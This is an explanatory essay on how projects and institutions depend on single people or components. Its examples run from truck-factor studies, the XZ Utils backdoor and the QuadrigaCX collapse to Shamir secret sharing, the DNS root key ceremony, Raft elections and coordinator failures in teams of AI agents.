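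This dependence usually grows without a plan. A programmer writes something useful in the evenings and gives it away. Others build it into their products because that is cheaper than writing a replacement, and more people build on those products. Each new company sends more requests but has little reason to supply a maintainer, since it gets the software whether or not it helps. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, describe single developers and small teams overwhelmed by commercial companies that depend on their work and contribute very little.

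Users rarely notice when a program's maintainer stops working on it, because the copies they have installed keep running. No contract or invoice names the maintainer, and a company may not even know it has the software if it came inside another product. The trouble starts when someone finds a security flaw and nobody repairs it.

### The truck factor

The *truck factor*, or bus factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project unable to continue. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimate it from a project's change history. They assume a project is in serious trouble once more than half its files have lost everyone who knows them well.

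They first score each developer's knowledge of each file:

degree of authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people have made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's highest score, so a file can have several authors.

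The algorithm then removes people one at a time:

1. Work out what share of the files still have at least one author.
2. If the share is below half, stop.
3. Otherwise, remove the developer who is an author of the most files, add one to the truck factor, and return to the first step.

Suppose Ana creates a file and then changes it twice, and Ben later changes it six times. Ana scores 4.09 and Ben 3.92, so both are authors. The project has ten files. Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 6 to 8, and Cara of files 9 and 10. Removing Ana leaves five files with an author, which is half, so the algorithm continues. Removing Ben as well leaves two, and the algorithm stops with a truck factor of two. If Ben had never worked on file 6, removing Ana would have left only four files with an author, and the truck factor would have been one.

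Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It was one for 45 projects and two for another 42, so 65% of the projects depended on one or two people. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had the highest truck factor, at 57.

The researchers then asked the developers whether the results were right. Among the 62 projects with usable replies, developers of 49 at least partly agreed with the list of main authors, but developers of only 30 at least partly agreed that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most who disagreed said someone else could take over.

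Some developers objected that authorship is a poor proxy for knowledge of the code. The formula gives a lot of weight to whoever created a file, which is why Ana outscores Ben in the example although he made three times as many changes. In six projects, developers replied that the supposed main author had handed over to other people. One developer pointed out that after enough time even the original author has to read old code afresh. Another argued that a project mostly loses institutional memory when someone leaves, which no program can measure unless all the project's communication is public. The algorithm also treats every file as equally important. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, scored 250 when the count included thousands of short installation recipes and two when it left them out.

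*Knowledge Islands* (2024), which presents a tool for visualising who knows what in a project, keeps the algorithm but replaces the authorship score with a measure of expertise that an earlier study had found to be more accurate. *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (2025) defines the bus factor differently, giving a project a factor of one if a single author made 80% of the recorded changes. By this definition, several projects important to open-source software more widely have very high factors, including 212 for gdk-pixbuf, an image library. That is almost four times the figure for Linux, but the two scales aren't comparable, because a count of changes gives a corrected spelling the same weight as a new feature.

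### What happens when the main developers leave

The 2019 study covered 1,932 popular projects, of which 315 (16%) had lost all their truck-factor developers at least once. Only 128 of those 315 (41%) recovered, meaning that at least one new person came to know enough of the code to count as a main developer.

In 86% of the recoveries a single person took over, so most of the rescued projects again relied on one active main developer. Existing contributors alone carried out slightly more than half of the recoveries, and newcomers alone carried out 41%. Nearly two-thirds of the recoveries happened within a year. When Avelino and colleagues surveyed the rescuers, 33 replied, and their most common motive was that they used the software themselves. The obstacle they mentioned most often was lack of time, followed by getting permission to change the official copy of the code, sometimes because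 the only people who could grant it had disappeared.

One respondent argued that none of this matters much, because anyone who needs an abandoned program can copy it and carry on. The 59% of projects that did not recover are imperfect evidence against that. The study followed the original projects, so it would probably count a project as lost if it continued as a copy under another name. But it also left out projects whose owners had openly declared them unmaintained, which would make recovery look more common than it is.

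Some of the departures may also have been long breaks. Avelino and colleagues treated developers as gone if they had made no changes for a year. They checked this cut-off against past behaviour and found that 18% of the main developers had at some point returned after more than a year of inactivity. *Myth* (2024) cites a study of 18 projects in which 45% of core developers disengaged for at least a year, and those who had abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back.

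A higher truck factor doesn't fully protect a project either. All six main developers of PointCloudLibrary, a large project for processing 3D scans, had left by June 2015. The nonprofit that had funded the project stopped updating its website in 2014, so the developers may have left for a shared reason. The truck factor is the number of people who would have to leave, but it doesn't measure how likely they are to leave together.

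### XZ Utils and the helpful stranger

A project with one tired maintainer can let in an attacker when it takes the obvious step of adding a second. This happened to XZ Utils, a set of programs for compressing files, when Lasse Collin accepted a new maintainer.

Collin had designed the XZ format with others between 2005 and 2008 and maintained the software without pay. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first small, harmless contribution in October 2021 and more over the following months. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Tan's work was waiting too long for approval. In May another account, named Dennis Ens, asked whether part of the project was still maintained. Collin apologised for his slowness and said Tan might take on a bigger role.

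The complaints got harsher. Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and accused Collin of no longer caring. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health issues and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy, added that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Mensching (2024), in *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects*, points out that the complainers never offered to help. Collin said he had long thought about finding a co-maintainer, but that person would need "the skills, time, and enough long-term interest". On 29 June he described Tan as practically a co-maintainer already. The complaining accounts had almost no other trace on the internet, and many people now believe that the attacker created them.

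By the end of 2022 Tan could change the official code directly, and from March 2023 Tan published the new versions. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a hidden back door that would have let the attacker run commands on many Linux computers without logging in. Tan and other suspicious accounts then urged the groups that package Linux for users to adopt it quickly.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, was testing a system when he noticed that the new XZ sometimes used more processing power than it should. He traced the cause and published a warning on 29 March 2024. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences", according to ThePrint. By the time of his warning, the back door had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but apparently nobody had used it.

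Both of the handovers that Burja distinguishes succeeded, since Tan received the authority to publish XZ and was good at the work. A trial period would not have exposed the danger, because Tan behaved well for more than two years, including over a year with direct access. Collin could not check who Tan was or what Tan wanted, whereas a board choosing a deputy can usually at least meet the candidate and call former employers.

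It is less clear how much the hurry mattered. About ten weeks after the first complaint, Collin called Tan practically a co-maintainer, and he had no other volunteer to compare Tan with. But he had wanted help before the pressure began. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* argues that paid and unstressed maintainers also welcome strangers' help, so a patient attacker would have a good chance of succeeding at many important projects. Exhaustion probably made XZ an easier target and weakened Collin's scrutiny, but a rested maintainer might also have accepted Tan.

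Similar approaches to other projects failed. Ginn and Arasaratnam report that the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, received emails under several names urging it to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in one of its projects and to make the sender a maintainer. The foundation refused. It had security policies, and its staff could discuss the emails with one another, while Collin had to answer his alone. Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend, among other precautions, that a second developer review every change, even a maintainer's, but a sole maintainer would first have to find someone to trust.

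Suspicion also discourages maintainers from accepting the help they need. In a Debian mailing-list discussion, *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Russ Allbery called it a "sad irony" that Collin had done exactly what people advise in his situation, by sharing the work and not holding it up to check everything himself.

Collin could recover the project partly because he had not handed over everything. Writing under his username, Larhzu (2024), he explains that Tan had access only to what the project kept on GitHub, while Collin alone controlled its main website and a separate code repository. He published clean versions on 29 May 2024, two months after the discovery. Larabel reports in *XZ 5.6.2 Released With The Frightening Backdoor Removed* that Sam James then became a supporting maintainer.

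### Ingress NGINX closes down

The people responsible for Ingress NGINX also failed to find successors and chose to shut the project down. The program works with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, and directs outside traffic to the right application. It began as an example of how to do this and became popular because it was flexible and not tied to any cloud company. For years, one or two people maintained it in their free time. *Ingress NGINX* (2026), a joint statement by two of Kubernetes' governing committees, cites internal research by the monitoring company Datadog that about half of cloud-native environments relied on the program.

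In 2024 the maintainers announced that they would wind down Ingress NGINX and build a replacement, InGate. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) records that even this announcement attracted no additional help with either program, and InGate never became usable. In November 2025 Kubernetes gave users about four months' notice that maintenance would end in March 2026, after which nobody would fix newly discovered security flaws. The project's code became read-only on 24 March, according to thiagocruzrj (2026).

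By then, new maintainers might not have been enough. Options that had once attracted users, such as the ability to insert their own configuration commands, had become security risks, and the committees concluded that they could no longer maintain the program "even if resources did materialize". It is therefore hard to say whether the project failed for lack of people or because of its design. A larger team might have replaced the risky parts years earlier. Neglect made the eventual repair harder, as lost practice with paper records would for the clinic that moved to computers.

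Users had to replace Ingress NGINX themselves, and every alternative required changes to their systems. Existing installations kept running, so a company that missed the retirement announcements saw nothing wrong. TechTarget's *CNCF Ingress Nginx retirement could leave some users at risk* describes a regulated user who noticed only during a later Kubernetes upgrade, though other experts thought such cases relatively rare. CERN, the European physics laboratory, was better prepared. According to CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, CERN had added several alternatives to its systems over the years, partly because each lacked some features.

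Some users could also rely on a company with a commercial reason to keep supporting the program. In *Update on the Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Application Routing add-on and Ingress-NGINX* (2025), Microsoft promised critical security patches until November 2026 for customers who used the program through its own cloud service. That gave them eight more months to move, but it didn't ensure that the project would continue.

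### Python elects a council

Python, now one of the most widely used programming languages, once depended heavily on its creator, Guido van Rossum. In 1994 an employee of the US standards institute wrote to the Python mailing list after a meeting where this dependence had been the main objection to using the language. People wanted to know "if Python would survive if Guido disappeared", as Avelino and colleagues recount in the 2016 study.

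By 2018 many other people knew Python's code, but van Rossum still had the final say on changes to the language, under the half-joking title "benevolent dictator for life". He gave up that role in July, after a bitter argument over a small addition to the syntax. He declined to name a successor and left the core developers, who could change the official code, to decide how to govern themselves.

They drafted seven proposals, which included a new single leader and a group of three. In December 2018 they voted for a five-member steering council, and the first council took office in February 2019. Python's governance document, PEP 13, sets out the main rules:

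- The core developers elect the whole council after each major release of the language.
- No more than two members may work for the same employer.
- If a member leaves early, the others may appoint a replacement for the rest of the term.
- Two-thirds of the core developers voting can remove one member or the entire council.

For about seven months after van Rossum stepped down, nobody had the authority to settle disputes over the Python language. The project could withstand the delay because other developers could keep fixing and releasing Python. The council that replaced him resembles Switzerland's Federal Council more than Yugoslavia's Presidency, since its members all answer to the same voters. Van Rossum also made the change easier by leaving voluntarily and serving on the first council. If he had died suddenly, the developers would have known the code just as well, but they would have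 had to design a constitution without him.

### The Linux kernel's plan to replace Linus Torvalds

Even with a truck factor as high as 57, Linux needs a succession plan, because the truck factor measures who knows the code, not who has authority over it. More than 100 maintainers look after parts of the kernel, and Linus Torvalds, who created it, normally combines their work into the official version. Others can do this too, and did so for a release in 2018, but until 2026 the kernel's documentation contained no procedure for choosing a permanent replacement for Torvalds.

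Williams (2026), in *Documentation*, submitted one that January and called it "a plan for a plan". It applies if the maintainers of the official version become unwilling or unable to continue, or to help arrange a transition:

1. Within 72 hours, the organiser of the last Maintainers Summit, an invitation-only meeting of senior developers, opens a discussion with the people invited to it. If the organiser can't, the chair of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board does so.
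2. Those invitees and the board meet as soon as possible, online or in person, and may bring in other maintainers. If there has been no summit in the past 15 months, the board decides whom to invite.
3. The meeting considers how to manage the official version in the long-term interest of the project and its community.
4. Within two weeks, a representative announces the next steps on a public mailing list.

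Like Iran's constitution, the plan fixes who will choose the successor without naming one, so nobody is the heir in the meantime. It also provides a backup organiser and a fallback if the guest list is out of date. The plan makes a rushed handover to whoever volunteers less likely, because the people choosing already know one another and the candidates' work. XZ could not have used this procedure, since Collin had no established group of colleagues to call together.

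The two-week deadline is only for announcing next steps, not for finding a replacement. The plan has no voting rule, so participants in the meeting would have to agree on how to decide before they could settle a contested choice. It also doesn't specify who determines whether Torvalds is unable to continue. His inability would be obvious if he died, but harder to establish if he were ill and wanted to stay. Whoever is chosen would still need access to the official copy of the code, which is easier to arrange if several people already hold or share the necessary keys.

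## Secret keys held by one person or divided among several

Whoever replaces Linus Torvalds can get the official code from colleagues who already have access to it. A successor who needs a cryptographic key may have no such help. The key is a long secret number, and anyone who knows it can spend the money or sign the documents it protects. If the only person who knows it dies, neither the board that appoints a new director nor the court that confirms the appointment can supply the number.

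### What Gerald Cotten's customers lost

Many people thought this had happened at QuadrigaCX, a Canadian exchange for bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Its co-founder and chief executive, Gerald Cotten, died in India on 9 December 2018. Quadriga announced his death five weeks later, and by 5 February 2019 it had closed and filed for protection from its creditors. It owed more than 76,000 customers about C$215 million, but the bankruptcy trustee, Ernst & Young, found only C$46 million.

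Cotten had controlled the funds alone since 2016, so it seemed likely that the keys had died with him. In the Ontario Securities Commission's *QuadrigaCX* (2020), the regulator's staff concluded instead that fraud had caused most of the loss. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Where did the Funds go?* gives this breakdown:

| What happened to the money owed to customers | C$ million |
|---|---|
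| Ernst & Young recovered or identified it | 46 |
| Cotten lost it trading on Quadriga under false names | 115 |
| Cotten lost it trading on three other exchanges | 28 |
| Cotten spent it on living and travel | 2 |
| Quadriga lost it in running the business | 1 |
| Staff could not explain it | 23 |

The largest loss began with false entries in Quadriga's records. Suppose Cotten credited an invented customer with C$10,000 and used that balance to buy bitcoin from a real customer. The seller now had a claim to C$10,000 that nobody had deposited. Cotten could sell the bitcoin to pay the claim if the price held, but if the bitcoin fell to C$6,000, he was C$4,000 short and had to use other customers' deposits. Prices fell heavily in 2018 and customers rushed to withdraw. According to the Ontario Securities Commission's *Downfall of Quadriga (2018)*, the exchange would probably have collapsed even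 if Cotten had lived.

No tribunal or court tested these findings, since Cotten was dead and Quadriga bankrupt. The staff also lacked proper accounts for the period after 2016. But even if lost keys accounted for the entire unexplained C$23 million, that would be less than a seventh of the C$169 million shortfall.

Quadriga's dependence on Cotten therefore did most of its harm while he was alive. Because he alone had access, nobody else could compare what the exchange held with what it owed. "Gerry was the gatekeeper," one contractor told the Ontario Securities Commission. Cotten claimed to keep customers' cryptocurrency in offline "multi-signature wallets", which release money only when several people approve. He also gave a contractor the address of a supposed offline store that was his own account at another exchange. Customers could not check either claim, because their balances existed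 only in Quadriga's internal records.

Most of the money that Ernst & Young recovered had been out of Cotten's reach. A bank had frozen C$25 million of it in January 2018, and a contractor held another C$6 million in bank drafts that he could not deposit.

A second key holder might have limited the fraud. If Cotten had needed someone's approval to send customers' coins to other exchanges, that person could have asked why and perhaps prevented the C$28 million loss on those exchanges. Making the false entries behind the C$115 million loss required no key. A second holder would have discovered them only by comparing the wallets with the customer records, so dividing the keys works best alongside an independent check of the accounts.

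The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO) now sorts custodians, the companies that store cryptocurrency, into four tiers and limits how much of a trading platform's crypto assets each tier may hold. Custodians in the second tier may hold all of a platform's assets, but they must provide independent assurance about how they manage keys, how many people must authorise a transaction, and whether their systems process transactions accurately. Custodians that meet only the basic requirements may hold up to 40%. CIRO decided against a single standard for all custodians partly because it could have left platforms dependent on even fewer of them.

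### Dividing a secret with a straight line

Copying a key protects against losing it, but each copy gives a thief another target. A *threshold scheme* divides a secret among n holders so that any k of them can use it but fewer than k cannot. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) introduced his version with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary locks, each possible group of five must lack the key to a different lock. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

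Shamir replaced the locks with points on a line. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To let any two of three people recover a secret, he used a line whose value at x = 0 is the secret and gave each person a different point on it.

Suppose the secret is 5. The calculation uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17. A computer picks a random slope between 0 and 16, in this case 3, so the line is:

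y = 5 + 3x (modulo 17)

Eva receives the value at x = 1, which is 8. Femi receives the value at x = 2, which is 11, and Gita the value at x = 3, which is 14. Any two of them can work back to x = 0:

- Eva and Femi see that the line rises from 8 to 11 in one step, so its slope is 3. One step back from Eva's 8 is 5.
- Femi and Gita also find a slope of 3. Two steps back from Femi's 11 is 5.
- Eva and Gita see a rise of 6 over two steps, which again gives a slope of 3 and a secret of 5.

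Eva learns nothing from her share alone. If the secret were 12, a slope of 13 would also give her an 8, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each possible secret from 0 to 16 fits her share with exactly one slope, and all the slopes are equally likely. The scheme uses remainders because in ordinary arithmetic, if Eva knew that the slope could not be negative, she could conclude from her 8 that the secret was no more than 8.

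If three people must cooperate, the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix. For a threshold of k, it uses:

y = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (modulo p)

The computer chooses the numbers a₁ to aₖ₋₁ at random, and p is a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders. For a real key, the computer can either use a prime far larger than 17 or split the key into blocks and divide each block among the holders separately.

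The scheme can also accommodate changes of staff. A company can give a new executive another point on the same line without changing the existing shares. If an executive leaves and may have kept a copy, the company can draw a new line through the same secret and issue new shares. An old share combined with a new one does not reveal the secret, but two old shares still would, so the remaining holders must destroy theirs. Shamir also shows how to give some people more weight. If any three shares can sign a cheque and the president holds three, the president can sign alone. This is convenient, but a thief who stole the president's shares could also sign alone, as with an undivided key.

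Shamir's scheme protects a secret in storage, but someone has to create the secret first, and the holders have to reassemble it to use it. In his example of a company that signs cheques electronically, a machine rebuilds the key from three executives' cards and then destroys it. A compromised machine could keep a copy. Multi-signature wallets avoid this weakness because each holder approves a payment with a separate key, so no machine needs to hold all the keys.

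### Losing access and preventing misuse

With a fixed number of holders, raising the threshold makes misuse harder but makes it easier to lose access. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable when the institution needs the key, and that one holder's absence makes the others' no more likely. If three people must all take part, the chance that they can't is:

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

If any two of the three are enough, access fails only when at least two are unavailable:

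3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

The same arithmetic applies to dishonesty. Suppose each holder also has a 5% chance of being corrupt, and that corrupt holders will work together.

| Who can use the key | Chance that access fails | Chance that corrupt holders can misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three together | 14.3% | 0.01% |

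Requiring two of three holders makes both misuse and lost access less likely than relying on one. Requiring all three almost eliminates misuse but makes lost access about twenty times as likely as requiring two. An institution can reduce both risks together only by adding holders. If the key requires any three of five holders, each risk falls to about 0.1%, but the institution has to train and keep in touch with five people. Computer engineers use similar arithmetic when several machines vote so that the majority can overrule a faulty one.

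The best threshold depends on whether losing access to the key or having it misused would do more harm. For the only key to a fund's bitcoin, permanent loss may be as bad as theft. For a key that can launch a dangerous machine, a delay is usually much less harmful than misuse. Access may be lost only until tomorrow if a holder is on a long flight, but perhaps forever if someone has destroyed a share by mistake.

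All these figures assume that the holders fail independently. A *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly separate components fail for one shared reason, can be far more likely than several unrelated failures at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event, such as a fire in the office where everyone keeps their shares, makes all the shares inaccessible. The chance of losing access then rises from 0.7% to 1.7% under the two-of-three rule, and is still 1.1% under a three-of-five rule. Moving some shares to another building would therefore help more than appointing two extra people.

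A threshold also determines how many holders can block a decision. If k of n holders must agree, any n − k + 1 of them can prevent action. Yugoslavia's Presidency required five votes out of eight, so four members could stop it from acting. Shamir recognised that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group whose members distrust one another, and suggested choosing k and n so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block it.

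### The cryptologists who could not count their votes

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for people who study codes and secure communication, locked itself out of the results of its own election. Members were electing three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025) through Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots and lets voters verify the count.

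The three members of the IACR's election committee each held part of the material needed to decrypt the result. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement, which explained that all three had to take part so that no two of them could collude to determine the outcome or read individual votes. One member then irretrievably lost his key, which the IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The ballots were intact and the other two members still had their keys, but nobody could obtain the result.

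Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identifies the trustee as Moti Yung. He resigned from the committee, and Michel Abdalla, whose term as the association's president was ending, replaced him. The IACR had scheduled the original vote for 13 October to 14 November. According to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election Results*, it opened a new vote on 21 November, with the same candidates and electoral roll, and scheduled it to close on 20 December. For the new election, the IACR required only two of the three keys and adopted written procedures for looking after them.

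heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. There was a case for that view. The association could repeat a failed count at the cost of about a month and some embarrassment, whereas it could never restore the secrecy of ballots that two dishonest trustees had read. A three-of-three rule may therefore be reasonable if collusion is a serious threat and each trustee has a reliable backup. But a backup is also a copy that someone might steal, and the association had no other way to recover from an ordinary mistake.

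Under the new rule, one trustee can lose a key without stopping the count, but two trustees acting together can now decrypt the ballots. Written procedures may therefore matter as much as the new threshold, because they make losing a key less likely. They can require each trustee to test their key before voting opens, when the committee can still replace it without asking anyone to vote again.

### The internet's root key ceremony

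The people who look after the root key of the domain name system, one of the internet's most important keys, have rehearsed its use since 2010. When someone types a web address, the system finds the numerical address of the right computer. An attacker who forged the answer could send the user to a fake site, so many domains sign their answers. A computer checks the signature on a name such as example.org by following a chain of keys up to the single root key.

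A thief with the root key could forge answers that pass this check. If every copy of the key were lost, the existing signatures would eventually expire, and computers that insist on valid signatures would reject genuine answers. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, therefore has to guard against both theft and loss.

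ICANN keeps the key inside tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, people gather at one of them for a ceremony at which they use the root key to approve the working keys for the next three months. The main roles are:

| Role | Number of people | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Leads the group through a detailed script |
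| Internal witness | 1 | Records what happens and any departure from the script |
| Safe controllers | 2 | Each opens one safe, containing either the devices or the officers' smart cards |
| Crypto officers | 7 for each site | Each has the key to a deposit box that holds a smart card; at least 3 must take part |
| Recovery key share holders | 7 | Any 5 can help restore the root key from an encrypted backup |

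ICANN employees fill the first three roles. The crypto officers and recovery key share holders are volunteers from the wider technical community, so ICANN cannot use the key on its own. The recovery key share holders don't normally attend, because ICANN needs them only if the devices at both sites fail. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies and publishes the records.

Access fails only if at least five of the seven crypto officers are absent. If each had a 5% chance of being unavailable, this would happen about six times in a million. But officers may have to cross an ocean to attend on a particular day, so 30% might be more realistic, and the chance of failure would then be about 3%. The ceremony can also be postponed, because the working keys approved at the last one remain valid for some time.

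The low threshold would be risky if the crypto officers were the only protection. If each had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three of the seven were corrupt would be about 0.4%. Assuming the same 5%, the designers aimed to keep the chance of a successful conspiracy below one in a million. Activating the devices therefore requires both three officers' cards and the cooperation of the employees who control the building and the safes.

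In February 2020 the lock on a safe in El Segundo failed, and ICANN had to postpone the ceremony for several days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. The threshold allowed for absent crypto officers, but having more of them would not have helped, because they all depended on that lock.

The pandemic then made travel difficult for almost everyone at once. In April 2020, ICANN held the next ceremony in El Segundo instead of Culpeper, with a small group of staff who could get there safely. Crypto officers who could not attend sent their deposit-box keys in tamper-evident packaging and watched by video. The group approved nine months of working keys instead of three, so nobody had to meet again until early 2021.

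This kept the system working, but it temporarily weakened the separation between ICANN and the volunteers, because ICANN's staff now held the officers' keys and also controlled the safes. The sealed packages and video would have helped outsiders detect misuse, but they could not physically prevent it, as the lack of an officer's key would have.

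## Groups of computers and AI agents led by one coordinator

ICANN's key ceremony could wait several days for a locksmith, but a busy website's database can rarely go more than a few seconds without a working leader. Engineers have therefore designed groups of machines that replace a failed leader automatically.

Large websites keep copies of their data on several machines, in case one breaks. If two machines accepted changes independently, one might record that a customer had cancelled an order while the other recorded that she had doubled it. The usual solution is to make one machine the leader, which puts all changes in order and sends them to the others, called followers. The leader would be a single point of failure without *failover*, the automatic transfer of work from a failed component to a substitute.

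### How machines elect a new leader

Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout introduced a widely used method called Raft in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (2014). It divides time into numbered terms, each with at most one leader:

1. The leader sends every follower a signal at short, regular intervals.
2. Each follower picks a random waiting time, typically between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and starts a new wait whenever a signal arrives.
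3. If the time runs out, the follower becomes a candidate. It raises the term number by one, votes for itself and asks the other machines for their votes.
4. Each machine has one vote per term, which goes to the first acceptable candidate that asks.
5. A candidate becomes leader if it gets votes from more than half of all the machines in the group, including any that have failed.
6. If no candidate gets a majority, the machines wait for new random times and try again in the next term.

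Suppose machine A leads a group of five in term 7 and crashes. B's waiting time is 170 milliseconds, C's is 210, D's is 240 and E's is 290. B's runs out first, so B starts term 8, and its requests for votes reach the others a few milliseconds later, while they are still waiting. C, D and E vote for B, which becomes leader with four of the five votes, including its own. The group has been without a leader for less than a fifth of a second.

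Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a five-machine group and timed the election of a new one. If the other four machines all stopped waiting for the leader at once, each would vote for itself and none would win. Without randomness in the waiting times, elections consistently took more than ten seconds. When the researchers spread these times randomly over 50 milliseconds, the slowest of 1,000 elections took 513 milliseconds.

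The new leader also needs the data. Under Raft, the leader writes each change in a log, copies it to the followers and confirms it to the user only after more than half the machines have stored it. A machine does not vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. In Burja's terms, the election hands over power, and the copied log serves as the skill handover. The replacement gap is close to zero because the machines are interchangeable.

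To elect a leader after f failures, the remaining machines must be more than half of the original n:

n − f > n ÷ 2, which means n > 2f

A group needs at least 2f + 1 machines to keep a majority after f failures. Five machines can therefore survive two failures, because the remaining three are still a majority. Adding a sixth machine wouldn't let the group survive a third failure, because a majority of six is four and only three would remain.

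Two candidates can't both win the same term, because each needs three votes and there are only five. A new leader must also have every confirmed change. At least three of the five machines have stored each confirmed change, and a new leader needs three votes, so at least one of its voters has the change and would have refused a candidate without it.

If a leader loses contact with most of the group but is still running, electing a replacement does little harm. Suppose a network break separates A, the leader, and B from C, D and E. A can still receive changes, but it can't confirm them because only two of the five machines can store them. The other three elect a leader for term 8. When the connection returns, A receives a message with the higher term number, becomes a follower and discards its unconfirmed changes.

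Computers running Raft need a majority to elect a leader, as Yugoslavia's Presidency did to elect its chair. The Presidency once failed to elect one for over a month, whereas Raft resolves a tied vote in a fraction of a second because the computers have no stake in which one leads.

### GitHub's 43-second network break

On 21 October 2018, GitHub engineers replacing failing network equipment cut the connection between two regional data centres for 43 seconds. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains that the company divided its data among several clusters. Each had a primary machine, which accepted changes, and replicas, which handled most requests to read data. A program called Orchestrator chose the primaries, and the machines running it used the Raft algorithm to agree on the choice.

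Orchestrator worked as configured and moved the primaries from the East Coast to the West Coast, but GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the break.

Engineers could not safely switch back, partly because neither coast had a complete copy of the data, as Packt's *GitHub October 21st outage RCA* explains. The old primaries on the East Coast had accepted changes in the last few seconds before the break that had not reached the West Coast, and the new primaries on the West Coast then accepted changes that the East Coast lacked. GitHub used Raft to agree on who should lead, but its databases confirmed each change without waiting for a majority to store it. Waiting for the other coast would have slowed every change.

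Programs on the East Coast now also had to send every change across the country, and many could not work with the delay. GitHub acknowledged that Orchestrator could set up arrangements that GitHub's applications could not support.

GitHub decided that protecting the data mattered more than restoring service quickly. Its engineers restored databases from backups, synchronised the copies and moved the primaries back east. Meanwhile, users saw out-of-date information. GitHub (2018) reported that it had ultimately lost no user data, but nine days later its staff were still reconciling a few seconds of changes by hand.

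In hindsight, GitHub would have done better to wait a minute for the connection to return, but waiting would have prolonged the outage if the old primaries had really failed. GitHub decided to stop Orchestrator from moving primaries between regions. This prevents a repeat, but leaves people to decide what to do if a whole region goes down.

### AI agents that work for another agent

An AI agent can be a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web or running code. Developers often put several under a *coordinating agent*, which divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Many call it an orchestrator, but it does a different job from GitHub's program of that name. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) compares the arrangement to a hub with spokes. The coordinator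 has the whole task and tracks overall progress, while the workers usually specialise, for example in coding or searching databases.

Suppose a retailer asks such a team whether to close a shop. The coordinator asks one worker for the shop's sales, another for its staff costs and a third for nearby competitors, but overlooks the penalty for ending the lease early. The recommendation may then be wrong even if every worker does its part perfectly. The workers can't notice the omission because, as Reid and colleagues point out, they generally don't see the full task. Even if a worker suspected a mistake, it could only report this to the coordinator, because it can't change the plan.

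Workers often can't see one another's results either. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two workers who each assume a different month for the end of a company's financial year. The coordinator receives figures that don't fit together and can't tell why.

### Whether coordinators cause failures or contain them

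In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced most failures in four teams of AI agents to the coordinator. They built the teams for online research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval, with GPT-4o as the coordinator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the workers. They ran the teams on standard tests and classified each failure by hand as the coordinator's (bad planning or choosing the wrong worker) or a worker's (bad use of tools). The coordinator was responsible for 67.7% of failures on average. Its share was highest in document retrieval, at 79.0%, and was 63.8% even in web browsing, where workers did worst.

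In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 679 tasks to teams of seven workers and changed only the model that coordinated them. The share of tasks completed ranged from 7% with DeepSeek-R1 to 44% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that reason at length often did badly. GPT-5's share of correct steps rose from 25% at high reasoning effort to 30% at low effort, perhaps because its own reasoning no longer crowded out the workers' reports. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

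The 67.7% probably overstates how often trouble begins with the coordinator. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a coordinator can often absorb a worker's error, but doing so makes its own job harder, and the eventual failure may then look like the coordinator's. They also measured how uncertain the coordinator was about which worker to call next:

uncertainty = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₇ log₂ p₇)

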